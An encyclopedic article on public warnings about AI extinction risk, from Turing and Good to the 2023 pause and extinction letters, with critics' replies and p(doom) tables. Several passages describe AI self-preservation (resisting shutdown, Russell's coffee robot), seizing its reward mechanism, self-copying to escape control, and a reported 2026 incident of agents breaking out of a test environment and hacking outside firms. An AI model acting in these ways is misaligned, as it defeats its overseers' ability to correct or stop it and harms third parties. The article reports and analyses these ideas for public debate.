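# Public warnings about AI by scientists and technologists, and the replies of their critics

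## What the public statements are and how to read them as evidence

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements in which scientists, engineers or public figures tell a general audience that AI could end human life or do lasting damage to human society. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave one of the earliest in 1951. For the next six decades, most warnings came from single authors. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, began to collect signatures under open letters about AI, and since 2023 heads of AI companies, their employees, clergy and trade unions have signed various warnings. Many critics of these warnings study discrimination, labour or corporate power. They object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI already harms and from the companies that build it.

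No experiment available today can show whether a future AI system will destroy humanity, so politicians and journalists rely on public statements instead. In June 2023, days after hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence warning, Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak, then the leaders of the United States and the United Kingdom, cited what "the pioneers of artificial intelligence" had told them (Critch and Russell, *TASRA*, 2023). A warning's weight as evidence depends chiefly on its exact wording and how its organisers found the signers, details that headlines usually leave out.

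### The terms

Extinction risk is the risk that all humans die. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story about fully automated companies that trade with one another, no longer need human customers, and use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live. Existential risk includes extinction and any equally severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian regime that can never be overthrown. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists three other classes besides extinction: humanity may stagnate permanently, reach its full technical powers in a hopelessly flawed way, or reach them and then ruin its prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves adds in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction counts as a catastrophe only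 if it comes early, because the physics of the universe will end humanity at some point anyway. Someone who puts existential risk at 10% is therefore not saying that there is a 10% chance that everyone dies.

A societal-scale risk is a risk of harm to whole societies, whether or not humanity survives. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash", when many firms' trading programs reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Present harms come from AI systems already in use. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI at Sheffield, gave the example of policing and job-interview software that makes errors and disadvantages women, people of colour and people with disabilities. The two categories overlap because Critch and Russell count harm to individuals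 as societal-scale if it is widespread enough.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat does not qualify, but a single system that outdid the best people at both physics and running an election campaign would come closer. Campaigners do not always use the same definition. The organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) wrote "essentially all cognitive tasks" in the text accompanying it, while Chase Hardin's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), has "most cognitive tasks". Developers could meet the "most" definition well before the "essentially all" one.

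Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. For example, a model might copy itself onto rented computers where its developer cannot find it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a research review that governments launched at a 2023 summit. It judged in February that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that the evidence did not allow a reliable forecast for later ones. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Whether that was a loss of control depends on whether staff could still have stopped the agents. It also depends on the definition, because the international report and the European Union's code of practice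 for general-purpose AI differ on which outcomes count.

### Kinds of statement

In an essay or interview, one person can give the whole argument, including its hedges, and the reader knows whose view it is but not how many colleagues share it. Turing warned this way, as did the mathematicians Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1966.

An open letter with demands has many signers, who ask somebody to do something. In March 2023, for instance, the Future of Life Institute and its signers asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. A letter of several paragraphs gives each signer plenty to disagree with, so organisers who want more names, or more eminent ones, write a short statement instead. The best-known, from the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, has 22 words. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained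 that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the organisers wanted to "open up discussion". In other words, they were trying to create common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing, knows that others know it, and so on. A professor who has worried in private and then finds hundreds of respected names on a list learns that colleagues worry too and that they know this about one another.

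Employees of frontier AI companies, the few that train the most capable models, have published joint letters, and some have resigned in public. Their testimony can be valuable because they have seen things that outsiders have not, but readers can seldom check it.

In a survey, researchers put the same questions to a group chosen beforehand and, unlike the organisers of a letter, also count the people who are not worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the largest of this kind, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a more recent one. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Survey answers can change with the wording of a question even when its substance stays the same (a framing effect), and the people who reply may differ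 from those who do not (non-response bias).

Critics publish counter-statements, and they often object more to the warnings' choice of subject than to the forecast. *Measuring the Machine*, a 2026 paper on how to evaluate AI, finds that "virtually all critics" of the 2023 letters thought the signers had neglected the problems of existing systems. The two camps can also support the same statement, as American trade unions and the Future of Life Institute did when they endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

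Five organisations recur in this history:

- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014, campaigns and gives grants to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies.
- The Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit in San Francisco that works to reduce societal-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy.
- AI Impacts is a research group, based in Berkeley, that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field.
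- The DAIR Institute (Distributed AI Research Institute), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021 after her departure from Google, studies present harms together with the people who suffer them.
- The AI Now Institute, which began at New York University in 2017, studies the economic and political power of the AI industry.

The table lists the main statements up to December 2026. It dates the superintelligence statement to the day of its public launch, which Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms. The Future of Life Institute's website shows other dates.

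| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1951 | Alan Turing, lecture and radio talk |
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, essay |
| 1966 | I. J. Good, essay |
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, open letter on research priorities |
| January 2017 | Future of Life Institute, Asilomar AI Principles |
| 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* |
| 31 March 2023 | DAIR Institute, reply to the pause letter |
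| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, interview on leaving Google |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, extinction statement |
| January 2024 | AI Impacts, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| 4 June 2024 | Current and former company staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* |
| June 2025 | AI Now Institute, *Artificial Power* |
| 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, *Statement on Superintelligence* |
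| 4 March 2026 | Coalition of civil-society groups, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* |
| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic, call for a global pause mechanism |
| 28 July 2026 | Company staff, *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, resignation from Anthropic |

### Questions to put to a statement

Organisers publish the names of people who signed but almost never the number who declined. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signers of the pause letter, reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. After publication anyone could sign, and more than 50,000 people did in less than two months. The total therefore mixes invited experts with members of the public. To check that signatures are real, the Institute verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has a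 staff member review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the signer or a public declaration by them. These checks guard against forgery but don't show whether the signers are typical of their profession.

*Pacing the Frontier* drew its signers from a narrower group. All 1,134 people on the first day's list worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and the count reached 1,324 within days, according to a post by Willison (2026). Calculating what share of employees supported the statement would require knowing how many had the chance to sign. Struckman and Kupiec could calculate a response rate for their own study because they wrote to 143 early signers and received 37 contributions, about 26%. They warn that their sample leaves out everyone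 who refused to sign.

Signers often agree to less than readers assume. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the pause letter but told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Almost none of the signers they heard from had much hope of a six-month pause; these signers wanted to catch the attention of developers, regulators or the public. A condition in the text can also limit what signers agree to. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) summarizes *Pacing the Frontier* as a request by staff for the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. An employee who doubts that it ever will could still sign.

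*What does the signer lose or gain?* A person who gives something up is more likely to mean what he says. Coxon left his research post at Anthropic and warned that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of its race, as Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*. The signers of the 2024 staff letter wrote that AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was much less risky for employees, at least at the two best-known companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it in a message that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

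Signing a warning can also benefit the signer. Some critics of the 2023 letters accused prominent signers of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, in this case to keep competitors out. Others remarked that several signers ran AI companies and could have paused the work themselves. Critics of the warnings have interests too, since they compete with the signers for the attention of the public and legislators. Neither side's interests bear directly on whether a forecast is true. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he is right.

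Public statements about AI can report findings or judgements. The 2023 extinction statement gave no probability and cited no study; it expressed its signers' judgement about priorities. Numerical estimates can also be judgements. Bostrom called estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century, from all causes, "fairly typical" among people who had examined the matter, and added that they rest heavily on subjective judgement. A survey of researchers yields a finding about what they think, but does not measure the danger. In a thread reprinted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is also a claim about belief, and a survey of those people could test it.

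By contrast, the International AI Safety Report cites research for its claims and recommends no policy, and it carries a disclaimer that its views should not be attributed to any individual contributor. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired it, also signed the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 call for a prohibition. Those signatures show what he wants done, but they don't carry the authority of the report's roughly 100 experts.

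Organisers sometimes claim more than their findings show. The Future of Life Institute released a poll with the superintelligence statement in which 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development and 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the same press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5%, including any who were unsure. Critics' statements need the same care. Sharkey is reporting research when he describes biased policing software, but his claim that AI poses "no existential threat" is a judgement about the future, like the signers' own.

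### Two people under one sentence

People who signed the 22-word statement of May 2023 can still hold very different views. They agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post of 1 June 2023, that he had signed the statement but does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as things worth serious effort, and had passed over the word "extinction". The headlines surprised him, and he resolved not to sign group statements again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people make a desperate effort to prevent it, also signed. He told Mark Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these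 letters warning about AI?*, that the sentence sounds true whether one thinks the problem is more or less under control or thinks that death is the default. He called it "a tent large enough to include me".

Neither man had to misstate his view, because the sentence contains no probability. Even a reader who notices the word "extinction" can sign with a very low p(doom), and Bostrom's arithmetic shows why. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at any time, about 10<sup>16</sup> human lives lie ahead. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would then save 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation. The calculation counts future lives equally with present ones and simply adds them up, which many people decline to do, but a signer who accepts it can call the risk a priority while thinking it very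 unlikely.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which went further than the statement itself. The signers had compared the priority of the dangers, not their size. The list of signers is sound evidence that many eminent people, including the heads of three leading AI companies, were willing to put their names to a statement about extinction. It does not show how many of them thought extinction likely, and Schneier signed without thinking so.

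## Warnings and dissent by individual scientists

Most of the arguments behind the later letters first appeared between 1951 and 2014, in talks and essays by people who disagreed about what the danger was.

### The early warnings

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme, Turing (1951) asked his audience to suppose that engineers could build machines that learn from experience. He argued that such machines would soon surpass human ability because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but did not explain how or why they would do so. In another BBC talk that year, he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought that, if it came at all, it would come within a thousand years.

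Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can escape its makers' control without being cleverer than they are. His example was a checkers program that reviews its past games and changes the weight it gives to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmers. The programmer no longer knows why the machine makes a given move and cannot work it out as fast as the machine plays. An off switch doesn't solve this, because people also need to know in time that they should use it. Wiener compared people in this position to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel the position of his legs.

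Speed matters most when the machine has the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he realized he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points and sacrifice the country, if the scoring left out what its people cared about. Wiener proposed making sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one its users really want. He doubted that obedience could replace this precaution because, he argued, no slave can be both completely intelligent and completely subservient.

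I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the argument about self-improvement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already wrote that an "explosion" of machine design could end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some catalogues date to 1966. It runs as follows:

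1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore better than people at designing machines. Since people designed the first one, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and the one after that, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

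Good left the second half of step 3 unstated. Chalmers states it in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis from 2010, and points out that step 4 assumes each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design. If each generation's improvement were only half as large as the previous one, the total gain would never reach twice the first. Whether automated AI research will show such diminishing returns is an empirical question that Good's argument cannot settle.

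Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who repeat the claim often omit this condition, but Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good also urged people to build the machine, and he began his paper by stating that human survival depends on building it early. In 1998, in a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. According to Barrat, nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony.

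Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned about intelligent robots alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that all three can produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The technologies also need no rare materials or large plants, so a small group with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction. He reluctantly took another argument from a manifesto by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, that machines could gain control without seizing it. People may hand them decisions one at a time, because the machines decide better, until switching them off would amount to suicide.

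Joy proposed that societies give up research into the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He conceded that verification would be hard because companies, not armies, were developing these technologies. The engineer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction, which covers all causes and so is of little use for judging the risk from AI alone.

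In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought Good's argument to newspaper readers in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent prompted by a Hollywood film. The nearest danger they described was autonomous weapons, followed by economic upheaval and later by machines that might outwit markets and political leaders. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was studying the problem. Three of the four sat on the advisory board of an institute they named, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the University of Cambridge (2014), but the newspaper's note about them did not mention their board membership.

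### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. Neither Hinton nor Bengio was known for warning about human extinction until 2023.

Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. In early 2023 he dropped that estimate, left Google and explained his reasons in interviews with *The New York Times* and *MIT Technology Review*. He had long assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain, but had come to suspect that digital models already learned in a better way. Thousands of copies of a model can train on different data and then combine the changes to their internal connections, so that each copy gains what the others learned, while people can only exchange sentences.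 The language models of the time also contained far more facts than any person knows, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

Hinton describes a danger like Wiener's, but adds the step that a system pursuing a goal works out subgoals. Staying switched on or gaining control helps with almost any goal, so either could become a subgoal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that Hinton said in September 2026 that AI might in this way come to want to get rid of people, even if no one used it maliciously.

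By late 2026 Hinton was talking more about regulation. In an interview on 6 October, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said he wanted developers to prove to independent assessors that a powerful model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must. He thought governments might have only one or two years to prepare. He considers AI too useful and profitable to stop, so he did not ask for a halt, but he has also said that people might have been better off never developing it (TechRadar, *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*). In November he shared the stage in Toronto with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) summed up their message as a "three-year alarm bell". A week later he spoke of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl'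 is coming*).

After using ChatGPT, Bengio shortened his estimate of how long human-level AI would take. In July 2023 he told the United States Senate that he had once thought it was decades or even centuries away and now thought it could take a few years or decades. He has written that a researcher finds it hard to accept that his life's work might do great harm. His May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, focuses on systems trained by rewarding good results, as many are. A capable enough system could get more reward by seizing the mechanism that delivers it, and would then have a reason to keep people from taking the mechanism back. Bengio proposes AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) he worries that society is not ready.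 In October he had urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier AI companies.

Both men co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with 23 others, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The paper warned of an irreversible loss of control over AI and estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. It asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to prepare rules that take effect once models reach dangerous capabilities. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, is more reserved. It says experts are widely divided on how likely loss of control is, and attributes this to their different expectations of what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them.

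### Personal probabilities

Journalists often ask such experts for their p(doom). Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, collected twelve answers:

| Person | p(doom) |
|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% |
| Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy | 50% |
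| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 46% |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–30% |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Vitalik Buterin, founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network | 10% |
| Yann LeCun | under 0.01% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% |

The list gives no outcome or period for any of the estimates, and the original statements differ on both. Hinton's, from December 2024, was for human extinction within three decades, and Yampolskiy's was for the end of humanity within a hundred years. Amodei's range, from 2023, was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, with no date. Christiano's 46%, also from 2023, was for humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post he gave two other figures that could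 also be quoted as his p(doom), 20% for most humans dying in that period and 22% for an AI takeover.

An average of the twelve would therefore not be the probability of any particular event. It would also depend on whom the compilers included. The mean is about 38%, using the midpoint of each range and the stated limit where someone said "over" or "under", but it falls to about 20% without the three highest figures. The figures are also not independent. Hinton has said that his own reasoning puts the risk above 50%, but that he gives a lower number because other informed people are less worried. Averaging his answer with theirs would count their opinions twice.

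### Scientific objections

LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." He had given one of his reasons in a 2019 *Scientific American* article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, which argued that people seek dominance because they evolved as social animals, and that a machine will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in. Russell answered in a public exchange that year that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without any urge to dominate, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that only a foolish designer would give a machine that goal without others that forbid harm, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they found them. So they disagree about whether designers can make such limits hold before a mistake becomes irreversible. In July 2026, OpenAI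 agents broke out of a test environment, although their designers had meant to confine them.

LeCun's other reason is that, in his view, models trained mainly on text cannot plan or understand the physical world. He has ranked their abilities below a house cat's. In a podcast in January 2022 he predicted that no such model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could describe this correctly within about a year. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is developing a different kind of AI, so he too has a commercial interest in whether text-trained models fall short.

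Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that fearing killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell instead compared AI development to a plan to move everyone to Mars with no thought for what they would breathe. In 2023 Ng told GPT-4 that it could start a nuclear war by calling a function, asked it to cut carbon emissions, and reminded it that humans cause them. The model did not start one and proposed a publicity campaign instead. This is fair evidence that its training worked against crude requests, but Hinton and Bengio fear more capable systems that act on their own for long periods, and those hardly existed when Ng ran his test. Ng also argues that AI could help against other threats to humanity, such as pandemics, which is a reason to want the technology but doesn't settle how dangerous it is.

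Melanie Mitchell, who studies intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that people infer too much from a machine's success at a narrow test. A program may pass an examination because similar questions were in its training data, yet fail at things any child can do. She also argues that the usual disaster story is incoherent, because a machine clever enough to defeat humanity would have the common sense to see that nobody wanted that. Her opponents answer that a machine could understand what people want without sharing their wishes, as a swindler does with his victims. Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. The share of the audience that considered AI an existential threat fell from 67% before the debate to 64% after it.

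The claim that AI can only recombine what it has seen no longer stands. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a famous prize problem (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, November 2026). Hinton told his October interviewer that GPT had taken minutes to design, run and report an experiment on a thirty-year-old idea of his, work that used to take a week. A proof doesn't test whether a robot could clear up an unfamiliar kitchen, so the part of LeCun's objection that concerns the physical world is less affected.

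Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on AI's limitations than on its slow adoption and people's control over it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to exploit because they had to reorganise their work first. They argue that hospitals, banks and other cautious institutions will adopt AI slowly, which gives society time to correct errors. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that an AI system gets power only where people grant it, and that people can restrict its permissions, monitor it and keep ways to shut it down. The usual reply is that automated AI research can proceed without these institutions adopting AI. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Grey and Segerie summarise, competition and technical breakthroughs lead to superintelligence within a few years, too fast for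 institutions to adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan took up that possibility in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They point to a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, from the same month, the research group Epoch AI similarly found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task taken from Epoch's work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. If this gap lasts, the argument that slow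 institutions will delay AI's effects remains largely persuasive. Another year of similar progress could close the gap, and the case made in *The missing quadrant* would then depend on slow institutions alone.

### What one expert's testimony can show

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for the same body of work, yet LeCun's estimate of the danger is more than a thousand times lower than the other two's. Knowing how neural networks function evidently does not settle how great the danger is. It does let an expert supply premises that others can check. For example, engineers can confirm Hinton's point that copies of a model pool what they learn, because they train large models that way. Other premises lie outside the expert's field. Good, a statistician, reversed his verdict because of international competition, a subject on which he had no special authority.

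These experts' forecasts have a mixed record. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use artificial neural networks, as the strongest systems now do, but he also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before 2000 (organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). In 2000, Joy thought self-copying nanomachines were quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built them. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, and later admitted that he had been wrong about the timing. LeCun erred in the opposite direction when he said that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it.

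Hinton and Bengio had strong reasons to keep believing that their life's work was harmless. They understand the technology and were persuaded otherwise, so their argument deserves a hearing from people who don't understand it. Their change of mind gives much less support to a specific estimate of the risk, such as Hinton's 10–20%, which he reached by lowering his own number out of deference to colleagues.

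## Open letters with demands: from the 2015 research letter to the 2023 call for a pause

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek complained in 2014 that hardly anyone was studying the dangers of advanced AI. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Tegmark, published an open letter that asked for more such research. In 2023 the institute asked companies to pause some of their AI research.

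### From research to restraint

The first letter grew out of a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. Musk and dozens of the other signers attended, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The institute announced the letter on 11 January in a post by Galef (2015), *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is optimistic. Its signers thought that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and their strongest word for danger was "pitfalls". They recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do", and attached a document with examples.

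Few AI researchers had a reason not to sign the letter. Its 11,251 signatories include Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, as well as the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Yudkowsky also signed. He and LeCun hold opposite views of the danger, but both could ask for research without changing their positions. Hinton signed eight years before he began to warn about extinction, so his signature doesn't show that he was alarmed in 2015. The letter brought in money four days after it came out, when Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research it recommended.

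In July 2015 the institute helped to organise a letter demanding a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Russell and Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had already signed, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The signatories meant weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. The ban would not cover cruise missiles, or drones whose targets people choose.

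The *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), which the institute keeps on its website, bases its case on the prediction that an arms race will follow if any major military power builds such weapons. Because the weapons need no rare materials, a point Joy had made about robots in 2000, the signers expected factories to produce them cheaply and some to reach terrorists and dictators through the black market. They conceded that using machines can reduce an army's casualties, but feared that this would make governments readier to fight. They also admitted to a professional interest, because a public backlash against AI weapons could harm the rest of their field.

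The institute's next conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles that CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, described as a major outcome of the meeting. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) come in three groups. Five deal with research and include a call for rival teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Thirteen deal with ethics and values, among them privacy, shared prosperity and a right to an explanation when a court relies on an AI system. The last five deal with longer-term issues and call for planning against existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, strictly controlling systems that improve or copy themselves, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

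Neither of the 2015 letters had mentioned existential risk. The principles did, but they set no deadlines and seldom specified who must act. A company could endorse all 23 without changing what it did. Six years later the institute quoted the twentieth principle, which says that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and complained that this was not happening.

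### What the pause letter contained

The complaint appears in the opening paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

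The argument begins with the claim that AI systems are now becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The footnotes cite two papers in support, OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and one by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI. Both companies stood to gain if readers found the model impressive. Later models support the claim much better than GPT-4 did.

The letter's second claim is that systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity. It cites 12 works in support, including four books, one of them by Tegmark. Some of the cited researchers objected, including three who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and rejected the letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Her paper argues that AI already in use can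 worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she pointed out that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to do so. Tegmark answered that citing someone implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them. Even by that standard, her work supports the sentence poorly, because the sentence is about human-competitive intelligence and she thinks AI can be dangerous without it.

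The letter then puts four questions to the reader:

| Question, in short | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| Should people let machines flood their sources of information with propaganda and falsehoods? | Societal-scale, and partly a present harm |
| Should they automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? | Societal-scale, concerning work |
| Should they develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outwit and replace humans? | Existential, possibly extinction |
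| Should they risk losing control of civilisation? | Loss of control, with or without extinction |

Half of the letter's questions would matter even if humanity were certain to survive. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes. Many readers nonetheless took the letter as a warning about the end of the world. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) described it as "hinting that AI might one day destroy humanity", which is a fair reading of the third question but not of the first two.

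The signers asked all AI developers to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, people could keep using existing systems, and developers could keep making them more accurate and easier to understand.

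The 2023 letter asked companies and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking compliance. The rules were to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials. A footnote cites as precedent an international principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". That standard is much lower, since a drug or a car can meet it without anyone having proved it safe.

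The letter also has a list of measures for developers and policymakers to work on in parallel:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and similar methods to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
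- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

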